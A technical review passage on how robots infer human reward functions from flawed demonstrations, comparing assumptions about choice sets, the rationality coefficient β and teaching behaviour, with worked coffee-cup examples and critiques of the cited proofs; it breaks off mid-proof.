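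Jonnavittula and Losey compared four learners: an ideal one that knew the true choice set, one that assumed the person could do anything, one that used only noisy alternatives, and one that used the full algorithm. Compared with the ideal learner, the one that assumed the person could do anything was more confident, and the two that assumed less were more cautious. The full algorithm identified what the simulated people wanted from their flawed demonstrations. The simulated people had various finite values of β, so the pattern in confidence can hold even when people aren't perfectly rational. But Jonnavittula and Losey wrote a short list of candidate reward functions by hand for each environment, which makes the inference much easier than it would be in a home.

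They then ran a user study, presented in 2021, with ten Virginia Tech students and a Franka Emika arm. The arm has seven joints, and the students controlled it with a joystick that moves in two dimensions. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks:

- Drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand.
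- Stack a marker precisely, while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion.
- Carry a cup of coffee upright, with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table.

The robot now had to infer continuous weights on several features instead of picking from a list. The learner that assumed the students could do anything reproduced their flawed demonstrations. Noisy alternatives alone weren't enough to infer what the students meant. The full algorithm came closest to the true weights and produced nearly optimal trajectories. In a survey, the students also rated it above the other two learners, and the differences were statistically significant.

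This is decent evidence that the algorithm helps when an interface stops people from showing what they want, but weak evidence that designers should underestimate people in general. The experimenters chose tasks that no student could demonstrate properly, so assuming that the students could give any demonstration was bound to be wrong. A fair test would include experts whose demonstrations were already good, to see what the robot loses by underrating them. The study also had only ten participants, all of them students rather than the elderly or disabled users the method is for. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning and may depend on the environment. Freedman and colleagues, working only in simulation, had instead recommended erring towards larger choice sets.

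### Later work on limited demonstrators

Losey's group kept the idea of comparing a person's behaviour with nearby alternatives, but its later papers don't settle which way to err. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score what the person did above randomly altered versions of it. They concede that this can go wrong when a person has a persistent limitation. For example, if someone can't reach across a table, every demonstration stops short of the goal. They suggest also asking the person to rank trajectories, because the person can still recognise one that reaches the goal.

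Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, return to comparing the person's behaviour with all possible trajectories. With continuous motion, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula becomes an integral that the robot can't calculate exactly. They use a sampling method in which the integral cancels out. In a study with ten people, this method produced lower error and regret than three older approximations. They group the 2021 algorithm with one of these, which estimates the integral from sampled trajectories. But the version they tested samples at random and doesn't look for simpler alternatives, so the result isn't evidence against deliberately choosing a small set of alternatives. The participants also pushed the arm by hand, which probably limited them less than a joystick would.

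Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, consider what the person might have meant to do rather than what else they could have done. Their robot learns to copy actions without inferring a reward function. It treats every action within a set distance of the demonstrated one as something the person may have meant, and looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays within those limits. A robot arm trained on human demonstrations of air hockey hit the puck more often with this method than with three others. The designer has to choose the distance, and if it is too large, the robot oversimplifies the task. The method suits people whose errors scatter around what they meant, but it seems less suited to the coffee drinker, whose intended trajectory may be far from anything they can produce.

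Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, start from the same problem, a person whose joystick allows only some of the movements the robot can make. They reward the robot for progress towards the goal, whatever actions it uses, without assuming a choice set. The robot learns from the demonstrations how close each situation is to the end of the task. When it explores a new route between two situations that it can already judge confidently, it fills in values for the steps between them, so it can discover shortcuts that the person couldn't show. On a real pick-and-place task, it took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a robot that imitated the person's actions.

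This works because the person reaches the goal, though slowly and awkwardly. Li and colleagues assume this explicitly. The coffee drinker never delivers a full cup, so a robot trained this way would treat a three-quarters-empty cup as its goal and find a faster way to reach that goal.

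## When assuming fewer options goes wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan gave designers the opposite advice in 2020. They suggest that a robot that has to guess what a person could have done should assume too many options rather than too few. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because leaving out options the person had and including options they didn't have are separate mistakes. Freedman and colleagues found the most damage when a robot made both at once.

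### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify wrong choice sets by two criteria. The first is whether the robot's assumed set is a subset of the person's real options, a superset of them, or a set that only partly overlaps with them. The second is whether the person could have chosen the option with the highest true reward across both sets. One of the six combinations is impossible, because if the assumed set is a subset, the person had every option in both sets, including the best one.

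Freedman and colleagues tested the other five classes in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A route starts in one corner and ends at a goal in the opposite corner, or after 35 steps. Reaching the goal is worth 2 points. The robot is given this value, but it has to infer how much the person minds lava and longer routes. The options come from a list of every route that would be best under at least one candidate reward function. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, giving 24 cases. The simulated person takes the best route in their own set. The robot updates its belief with the Boltzmann formula and then maximises expected reward.

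Because the benchmark is a robot that knows the person's real options, regret is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Superset | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Partial overlap | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Superset | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
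| Partial overlap | No | Varies | 2.06 |

Subsets lowered the entropy of the robot's belief by 0.256 on average, and supersets that shared the best option raised it by the same amount. This is the opposite of Jonnavittula and Losey's result, in which small sets make a robot cautious. Independent random draws would be very unlikely to produce exactly opposite figures for the two classes, so Freedman and colleagues probably used the same pairs of sets for both and swapped the sets in each pair. If so, the two rows are a single finding.

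The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The averages depend on a few bad cases. When the assumed set was a superset and the best option was out of the person's reach, the largest regret was 1.64. When the sets only overlapped, the largest was 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal. That case accounts for half of the class's average regret of 2.06.

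The overlapping sets mislead the robot so badly because they can make the person's choice look like the worst one available. In one of the paper's examples, the person has two poor routes and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. If the robot's set includes both, the robot sees that the person avoided the worse route and correctly infers that they dislike lava, although it wrongly infers that they like long routes. If the robot's set leaves out the worse route and adds better ones, the person's choice is the longest route in the set and crosses the most lava. The robot then concludes that the person likes long routes and lava, when they actually dislike both.

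Freedman and colleagues base their advice on this comparison. A larger assumed set is more likely to contain everything the person could do, so it is less likely to produce this reversal. Their second argument, that supersets had negative regret when the person could choose the best option, is weak. The average regret was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With 24 cases, the standard error is about 0.10, so the benefit could easily be zero.

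Their figures also give a designer some reason to prefer a true subset. Average regret was 0.04 for subsets, compared with 0.228 for supersets containing something better than the person could do. The samples are too small to establish that difference, but it is consistent with Jonnavittula and Losey's advice. So is the case of the person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, where the robot assumed one route too many and its regret was nearly three times the average for that class.

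### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that a wrong choice set causes no loss on average if mistakes are equally likely in either direction and the person would choose the same option from either set. The proof also assumes that the person's reward function is drawn from the robot's prior, and that the robot updates its belief with the Boltzmann formula, keeps β fixed, and maximises expected reward.

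Let R(X) be the true reward that the robot earns if it assumes set X after seeing the person's choice. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If the person has Y and the robot assumes X, the person still makes the same choice, so the regret is R(Y) − R(X). The two cases are equally likely, so their regrets cancel out. The expected change in entropy is zero for the same reason.

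A perfectly rational person will make the same choice from either set of options if both contain the best one. But the coffee drinker would choose differently if they could carry the cup level. The theorem doesn't support either paper's advice, because a designer who follows a rule for which way to err no longer makes evenly balanced mistakes.

### How a smaller set can raise confidence

Jonnavittula and Losey's proof that small option sets make a robot cautious assumes that the person is perfectly rational. If the person is only noisily rational (finite β), leaving out options the person really had can make the robot more confident.

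Suppose a skilled person carries the coffee without spilling any. They could also have made any of ten very similar movements that each spill 10%, or emptied the cup. β is 5, and the robot starts out undecided between "keep upright" and "spill".

| Options the robot assumes | Probability of the clean carry under "keep upright" | Probability of the clean carry under "spill" | Belief in "keep upright" |
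|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 14% | 0.6% | 96% |
| Clean carry and full spill only | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Someone who wants the cup upright would be fairly happy with any of the near-copies and would often pick one of them, which makes the clean carry a rather unlikely choice. Someone who wants to spill coffee would usually empty the cup, so the near-copies make little difference to what they do. Dropping the near-copies makes the clean carry seven times as likely for the first person but only about a tenth more likely for the second. The entropy of the robot's belief falls from 0.25 bits to 0.06.

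The Boltzmann formula gives a general rule for this. If C is the full set of options and S is the smaller set, then for any choice c in S:

P(c | r, S) = P(c | r, C) / P(S | r, C)

P(S | r, C) is the probability that a person with reward function r, choosing from all of C, would pick something in S. Dropping options therefore shifts the robot's belief towards the reward function that made the dropped options more likely. The robot becomes more confident if it already favoured that function, and becomes less confident or switches to that function if it favoured the other one.

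With the skilled person, the near-copies fit "keep upright" better, and the robot had already inferred "keep upright". With the original coffee drinker, the robot inferred "spill" when it assumed the person could perform all five trajectories. The trajectories the person couldn't perform fit "keep upright" better, so dropping them corrected the robot's inference.

This shows that a smaller set can raise confidence, but it doesn't show that near-copies explain the results in the lava grids. Testing that explanation would require checking which routes each random subset left out. A finite β can't be the whole explanation either, because small sets still made the robot cautious in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations.

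The extra confidence may not be a mistake, because people don't seem to treat near-copies as separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A different group also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. Only 37 people saw the larger set, but the difference between 41% and 23% was statistically significant.

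Bobu and colleagues propose a model that gives an option less weight when many others resemble it. In the coffee example, if the ten near-copies together counted as one option, the robot would be 98.9% sure of "keep upright". The robot that ignored the near-copies, at 99.3%, would be closer to that figure than the robot that knew the full list and counted each one separately.

A small set can also be unreliable because the results depend on which options happen to be in it. In the same paper, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, and the robot compared each demonstration with random samples of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the Boltzmann model's conclusions varied more between small samples than the new model's, but this difference disappeared at 300 trajectories. However, when the robot learned from all twelve people's demonstrations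 together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

### A small set is not always a subset

Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee covers only sets in which every option is one the person could do. A designer who assumes a short list of options may not meet that condition. In the coffee example, the person could spill 75% or 100%, and spilled 75%.

| Options the robot assumes | Mistake | Belief in "spill" |
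|---|---|---|
| 75 and 100% | None | 22% |
| 25, 50 and 75% | Adds two options, leaves one out | 92% |
| 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Adds two options | 78% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Adds three options | 92% |

Whether the person could have chosen the options matters more than how many there are. The set of three is as misleading as the set of five because it makes the person's choice look like the worst available, as in Freedman and colleagues' most damaging cases. Restoring the full spill, which the person could have done, lowers the belief in "spill" from 92% to 78%, the benefit Freedman and colleagues expect from a larger set. Adding the clean carry, which the person could not have done, raises it back to 92%, as Jonnavittula and Losey warn.

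Economists have found the same asymmetry for people whose choices follow a logit-style model. In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain that including unavailable options biases estimates of people's preferences, whereas using a suitable subset of their real options gives the right estimate with enough data. They simulated 1,000 people making ten choices each from up to five options, with a true preference weight of 2. When 30% of the people had only two options and the model assumed all five, the estimated weight was about 0.86.

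In that simulation, people's missing options were random, and the error made their preferences look weaker rather than reversed. The coffee drinker, by contrast, lacks exactly the options they would have preferred. This difference may partly explain why assuming large sets tended to make the robot underconfident in Freedman and colleagues' experiment, where the sets were also random, but overconfident in Jonnavittula and Losey's, where people had systematic limitations. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic.

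Even a subset containing only options the person had can mislead the robot if the robot used the person's choice to build it. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) revised their method for this reason in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*. The robot can use the ordinary logit formula with a subset only if it would have been equally likely to arrive at that subset whichever of its members the person chose.

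Suppose a person has the twelve options from the near-copies example and wants to spill the coffee. The robot always compares what they did with emptying the cup. About 89% of the time, the person empties it, so the robot has nothing to compare this with and learns nothing. The rest of the time, the person slips and spills little or nothing, and the robot treats this as evidence, at odds of at least 90 to 1, that they want the cup upright. After 50 demonstrations, we would expect about five such slips, and the robot would be almost certain of the wrong reward function, even though every option it considered was available to the person.

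A perfectly rational person never makes mistakes, so this doesn't contradict Jonnavittula and Losey's proof. But their algorithm builds its alternatives from the demonstrations, so it may have the same problem with people who do make mistakes. The harm in practice may be smaller than in this extreme example. Crawford and colleagues report that in their simulations, sets that broke the condition did no worse than a set that met it.

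### Worst cases and averages

The papers also judge a choice set by different standards. Jonnavittula and Losey base their advice on the worst case for a perfectly rational person. Freedman and colleagues' theorem and most of their experimental results concern averages, although their paper also describes the worst case for overlapping sets.

Both papers' results can be correct. A designer might accept a small average loss to avoid a rare, confident mistake with hot coffee, but prefer the better average if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Neither paper measures how often real people's limitations produce each kind of wrong set, so a designer can't tell from their results which approach would do better on average.

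### Choosing the options in practice

A designer should include an option only if there is good reason to think the person could have done it. Some of these options should be worse than what the person did, or the robot can't tell what the person was trying to avoid. As far as possible, the designer should choose the options by a rule that doesn't depend on which one the person picked. The designer should avoid a short list of plausible-looking trajectories that includes things the person can't do and leaves out their real failures.

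Designers don't have to commit to a single set. Crawford and colleagues describe an approach that goes back to Charles Manski in 1977, which averages over the choice sets the person might have had:

P(c | r) = the sum of P(C) × P(c | r, C) over all possible choice sets C

Suppose the coffee robot thinks the person is equally likely to have all five options or only the last two. After one 75% spill, it is 65% sure of "keep upright". If the person spills 75% twice more with the same options, this rises to 96%, because someone who wanted to spill coffee would probably have emptied the cup by then, whichever set they had. A robot that assumed all five options would be almost certain of "spill".

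The disadvantage is that the number of sets to consider doubles with each additional option. Crawford and colleagues mention one paper that limited its estimates to ten options for each person. The robot also needs reasonable probabilities for the sets, and its answer can still be biased if it gives non-negligible weight to sets the person could not have had.

Sometimes the person does something outside the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues recommend treating this as proof that the set is wrong and falling back on a safe default behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs assume that the robot adds the observed choice to its set, which is easy to do but can hide the problem. Suppose a designer had assumed that the coffee drinker would spill either 25% or 50%. If the drinker spills 75%, the robot should conclude that it has misjudged what they can do. If it only adds 75% to the set, it has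 the three options from the table above and becomes 92% sure that they want to spill.

If the robot's assumed set of options is wrong but still contains the person's choice, the robot gets no such warning. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it could look for unrealistic combinations of choices and sets, and check its assumptions with the person. Some recent systems ask for help when demonstrations are unclear, though they don't test the choice set. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for aspects of the task that vary a lot between demonstrations, explains in words what it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations that address it. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than requests about random aspects of the task. The method would probably help the coffee drinker less, because spilling about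 the same amount every time may look deliberate, and the same physical limit would affect any new demonstration.

Asking the person to compare two trajectories avoids that limit, and the robot no longer has to guess their options. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to decide which pairs to show. The robot that assumed all five trajectories is 92% sure of "spill". Suppose it asks the coffee drinker to choose between a clean carry and a full spill. If they choose the clean carry and β is still 5, the robot becomes 92% sure of "keep upright".

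## Assuming the person makes more mistakes

A robot has to guess both what a person could have done and how reliably they pick the better options. The rationality coefficient, β, represents this reliability. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) advise designers to measure β where they can and to guess low where they can't. They found that earlier work usually set β to 1 or another fixed value, regardless of the type of feedback. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply β.

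### What a wrong β does

If β is too high, the robot treats mistakes as intentional. The coffee drinker who can spill only 75% or 100% of the cup wants to keep it upright. Their true β is 5, so they empty the cup by mistake 22% of the time. The table shows what a robot that started undecided would conclude from one such mistake and from three 75% spills.

| Assumed β | Probability of a full spill under "keep upright" | Belief in "spill" after one full spill | Belief in "keep upright" after three 75% spills |
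|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% | 68% |
| 5 (correct) | 22% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |

If the assumed β is too low, the robot discards information. With an assumed β of 1, it needs fifteen 75% spills to become as confident as it should be after three.

In this example, a wrong β changes how fast the robot becomes confident but not which reward function it favours, because the two candidates are mirror images. With other candidates, assuming a high β can also make the robot favour the wrong one. Suppose a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over. Tilting is worth 1 to them and flipping 0, and their true β is 1, so they tilt it about 73% of the time. The robot compares this reward function with a rival in which flipping is worth 0.1 and tilting 0. In ten demonstrations, the person tilts the cup seven times and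 flips it three times.

| Assumed β | Belief in the true reward function | Entropy of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 53% | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

When the robot assumes a high β, it favours the reward function under which the person's mistakes lose the least reward in total. The three flips lose 3 units under the true reward function, while the seven tilts lose only 0.7 under the rival. A robot that assumes a β of 5 is therefore almost certain that someone who usually tilts the cup would rather flip it, and more demonstrations in the same proportions make it more certain. Underestimating β never leads to this error in this example.

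### Three propositions and their proofs

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions:

- If the person always makes the best choice, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the robot assumes. In other words, no other reward function makes the person's choice more probable.
- The robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, as measured by the entropy of its belief.
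- If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

If all three hold, a low β does no harm when the person is perfect and limits the damage when they aren't.

The proof of the third proposition shows that if the person's choice is worse than their best option by d, its probability is at most exp(−βd). For the coffee drinker's full spill, d is 0.25, so this limit is 29% at a β of 5 and 0.7% at a β of 20. The limit falls as β rises, but the probability can rise first. Suppose a person who wants the cup upright could follow any of the five trajectories, from no spill to a full one, and spills 25%. The probability of that choice is 20% at a β of 0, 26% at 2, 20% at 5 and 0.7% at 20. It starts to fall only when the choice becomes worse than the average choice the model predicts.

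A low probability under the true reward function also isn't harmful by itself, because the robot compares how likely the mistake is under each candidate. At a β of 20, a 25% spill is far less likely from someone who wants to spill coffee than from someone who wants to keep it upright, so the robot is over 99.99% sure of "keep upright". A high β does damage when the mistake loses less reward under some wrong candidate than under the true one.

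The proof of the first proposition has a gap because it compares the numerators of the Boltzmann formula but leaves out the denominators, which also depend on the reward function. For example, suppose two reward functions both give option A a higher reward than option B, one by 1 unit and the other by 10. With a β of 1, a person chooses A 73% of the time under the first and 99.995% of the time under the second. If the person chooses A, the second function fits that choice better even when the first is the true one. The same happens at every finite β above zero, so the proposition needs some limit on the scale of the rewards.

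In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues did limit the scale, by giving every candidate's list of weights a length of 1. This excludes the pair above, but the proposition can still fail. Suppose a person prefers a red tile to a blue one, and their true weights are 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue. Weights of 0.71 and −0.71 have the same length and a wider gap, so they fit the choice better, though they wrongly imply that the person dislikes blue. A weaker claim is true without any limit on scale. If the person picks the best of n options, that one choice can't shift the odds against the true reward function by more than a factor of n, because the true reward function gives the best option a probability of at least 1/n at any β.

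The proof of the second proposition considers only the two extremes. At a β of 0 the robot learns nothing, so a uniform belief stays uniform. As β goes to infinity, only the candidates that rank the person's choice first remain. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as β rises. In the second table above, the entropy rises from 0.84 to 1.00 bits as β goes from 1 to 2, because the robot's belief is shifting from the right reward function to the wrong one and becomes less certain along the way.

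The advice to guess low is still sensible, but the experiments support it better than the proofs do.

### Measuring β with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues add a calibration phase to measure β. The designer tells the person which reward function to pursue, watches what they do, and picks the β that makes their behaviour most probable. Because the designer has set the reward, the robot can separate β from the reward's scale, which it can't do with ordinary demonstrations.

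Suppose the designer asks the coffee drinker to keep the cup upright, and they manage the smaller spill eight times out of ten. Setting the odds of 8 to 2 equal to exp(0.25β) gives a β of 5.5, close to the true value of 5. But the estimate is imprecise, because seven successes would give 3.4 and nine would give 8.8. The person also has an 8% chance of succeeding all ten times, which would make the best-fitting β infinite. A designer with little calibration data therefore has reason to choose a value below the estimate.

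Calibration can also limit the damage from a wrong choice set. If the robot thinks all five trajectories were possible, the coffee drinker seems to do worse than someone choosing at random, so the best-fitting β is 0. The robot then ignores their later demonstrations, which wastes data but is much safer than becoming 92% sure that they like spilling. The designer can also take an estimate that low as a sign that the human model doesn't fit.

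Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that people may not easily adopt a reward function that someone else gives them. They suggest that a designer could instead estimate β and an unknown reward function together, but this requires a limit on the reward's scale.

### What happened in the grids

Ghosal and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated grids of 10 by 10 squares. Each square has one of four colours, and the reward function gives each colour a value. The simulated person gives one of three kinds of feedback: a demonstration, a comparison between two routes, or a stop signal that marks where the robot should halt on its planned route. The robot calibrates β on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then infers an unknown reward function from five more.

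The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average. When the person's true β was well below 1, a robot using the fitted value earned much more reward than one using 1, and about as much as one using the true value. When the true β was above 1, using 1 barely reduced the reward, although the inferred weights were further from the true ones.

A test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) supports similar advice for a newer method. It paired each of four true values of β with each of the same four assumed values. It compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator put on the best action, but didn't measure regret. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it underestimated β. The pattern changed with more data, but a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

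Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, shown on screen as points for each colour. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. For each reward function, they fitted β to the person's data from the other four, then compared the result with what they got by assuming a β of 1.

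The fitted β gave better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Comparisons showed no significant difference (p = 0.34), probably because people answered them almost perfectly, so assuming β = 1 only made the robot too cautious. The study produced 35 trials, but five trials from one person aren't independent. If the tests treated them as independent, as the paper's error bars do, the p-values are too low.

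### When a low guess isn't cautious

Assuming a low β makes a robot cautious if it keeps a belief over reward functions of a fixed scale, but if it picks the single best-fitting reward function of any scale, it overestimates how strong the person's preferences are. For example, if the robot assumes a β of 1 for someone whose true β is 5, it will infer preferences five times as strong as the real ones.

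Assuming that a person makes more mistakes than they do, which means underestimating their β, matters when a planner weighs their wishes against someone else's. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person and divides the weights fitted to their choices by that estimate, so underestimating one person's β overstates how much they care. The paper's bound on the resulting error also has the estimated β in the denominator, so a low estimate makes the bound looser.

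The same distortion can occur within one person. Suppose someone cares equally about avoiding spills and keeping the cup away from a laptop. Their β is 5 when they answer comparisons about spills, but 1 when they use a clumsy joystick to show how far from the laptop they want the cup. If the robot fits both with a β of 1, it will conclude that spills matter five times as much, and may carry the cup too close to the laptop. It would have got the trade-off right if β had been wrong by the same factor for both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also limits the scale of its candidates. It extends its guarantees to a wrong β, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

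A robot that chooses its own questions also needs to know how reliable each kind of feedback is. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop signals and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three often asked for the wrong kind, and using the correct β mattered more for choosing questions than for interpreting the answers. Even when all three have the same β, comparisons are more informative if it is low and demonstrations if it is high. A careless demonstrator may pick one of many options that reveal little, whereas the robot can choose two informative options for a comparison.

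### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A good choice of β deals with random mistakes, but not necessarily with systematic ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as looking only a few steps ahead, overrating their luck or giving extra weight to losses. They compared a robot that knew each person's bias with one that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. The robot with the wrong model sometimes made such poor inferences that it would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior.

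In one example, a person on a frozen lake can walk to a reward at the top or one at the bottom. They look at most four steps ahead, so they notice only the bottom reward and head for it. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the top reward can't be worth much more than the bottom one.

A low β delays this problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose the bottom reward is worth 1 and the top one 4, and ignore the difference in distance. The robot starts undecided between the truth and a rival reward function under which the top one is worth nothing. With an assumed β of 1, its belief in the truth drops to 6% after the person goes to the bottom once. With a β of 0.1, it drops to 45% after one trip, 11% after ten, and below 0.01% after fifty. The delay is useful only if the robot uses it to check its model or get a different kind of evidence.

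Ghosal and colleagues are more positive about fitting β to biased people. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but didn't help with optimism. For a simulated person with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the person, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random.

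These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, who didn't fit β to each bias. A β of 10 treats a biased person as highly reliable, so some of the harm they found may come from overestimating β. In line with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that learning from short-sighted people got worse when they raised the assumed β from 1 to 5, and better when they lowered it to 0.5. The two papers also used different measures. Chan and colleagues used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident errors. With 64 equally likely candidates, a robot that learns nothing has a log loss of 4.2, while one that gives the truth a one-in-a-million chance has a log loss of 13.8. Ghosal and colleagues measured the reward lost, which may be small even when the robot's belief is badly wrong.

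Fitting β can fail in two ways. With optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value measured on a known reward function didn't carry over well to an unknown one. With extremely short-sighted people, β did carry over and the model predicted their behaviour well. But the predictions were about equally good under every candidate reward function, so the robot couldn't tell which was true.

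Chan and colleagues found that a robot that knew the type of a person's bias, but not its strength, often did much better than one that assumed random error. If the robot models the bias, biased behaviour can even be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. A robot that knew how far ahead the driver planned learned almost nothing from the first driver and about half of what there was to learn from the second. It would lose some of that information if it treated the second driver's behaviour as random error.

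Evidence from real people suggests that modelling their short-sightedness helps predict their actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model in which people look a limited distance ahead that varies with the situation. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, the model raised prediction accuracy from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. However, the reward function it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come from better modelling of how people plan rather than what they want.

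### Fitting β to individuals and tasks

Recent methods no longer assume that one β suits everyone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator their own β and bias, where bias is a difference between the reward they pursue and the true one. In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, the resulting policy did 30.3% better on average than one from a standard method that treated all demonstrations alike. The improvement was greatest when demonstrators were consistent but biased, the case that a low β handles worst.

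Many combinations of reward and bias can explain the data equally well, so Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that their method finds the true reward function. For complex tasks, they penalise large individual biases so that the method doesn't attribute everything in the data to these biases. This helps when people's biases differ, but nothing in the method separates a bias that everyone shares from the reward.

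β can also vary between judgements, as in Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, who lower it for individual ratings of language model answers that are probably biased. Merker and colleagues instead use a separate β for each feature of the task. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. With a single β, the robot would take this as evidence that they don't care about the distance. With a separate β for distance, it can also consider that they cared but weren't paying attention.

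The demonstrations can't distinguish a feature whose β is zero from one whose weight is zero, because the model multiplies the two and the product is zero either way. The robot therefore has to ask for new demonstrations. People gave more informative ones when the robot explained what it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched what it had learned.

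## Assuming the person is not trying to teach

People who know that a robot is learning from them may do a task differently, to make the goal obvious. A robot that expects this can learn more from each demonstration, but it can also infer a lesson that the person didn't intend. Milli and Dragan argue that a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach should assume that they won't. This assumption usually leads the robot to draw weaker conclusions, as does assuming that people have fewer options or make more mistakes.

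### The grass and the pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal to learn whether the grass is fine to walk on. The pavement is known to be always fine. If the grass is fine too, the two routes are equally good, so a literal person takes each half the time. A pedagogic person always takes the grass, because this shows the robot that the grass is fine. If the grass is off limits, both kinds of person take the pavement.

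Suppose the robot starts undecided about whether the grass is off limits, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is literal, gives this choice a probability of 1 if the grass is off limits and 1/2 if it is fine, so it becomes 67% sure that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot assumes that a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine, so it becomes certain that the grass is off limits. If the person really is a teacher, the pedagogic robot is right and the literal robot is more doubtful than it needs to be. But if the person is literal and happened to take the pavement when the grass was fine, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that the grass is off limits.

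An invented follow-up puts a price on these mistakes. The robot now has to make a delivery, across the grass if that is fine and along the pavement if it isn't. The right route earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot can also ask the person first, which guarantees the right route but costs 0.2. After someone takes the pavement, the literal robot expects 0.67 from following them and 0.8 from asking, so it asks. The pedagogic robot sees no need to ask. If someone walks on the grass, both robots cross it too. With the grass fine in half of all cases, the average payoffs are:

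| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 0.9 | 0.85 |

### The ranking and its proof

The delivery is a common-payoff game, meaning the person and the robot receive the same payoff. This payoff can be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference.

Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the person behaves as H and the robot as R. H0 and R0 are the literal person and robot, and H1 and R1 are the pedagogic ones. Milli and Dragan prove that in every common-payoff game:

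U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof uses two definitions. Each robot is a best response to the person it assumes, which means that no other robot would earn more with that person. The pedagogic person is an improving response to the literal robot, which means that they do at least as well with it as a literal person would. They don't have to be the best possible teacher. The three inequalities then follow one at a time:

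- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is a best response to H1, so R0 can't do better with that person.
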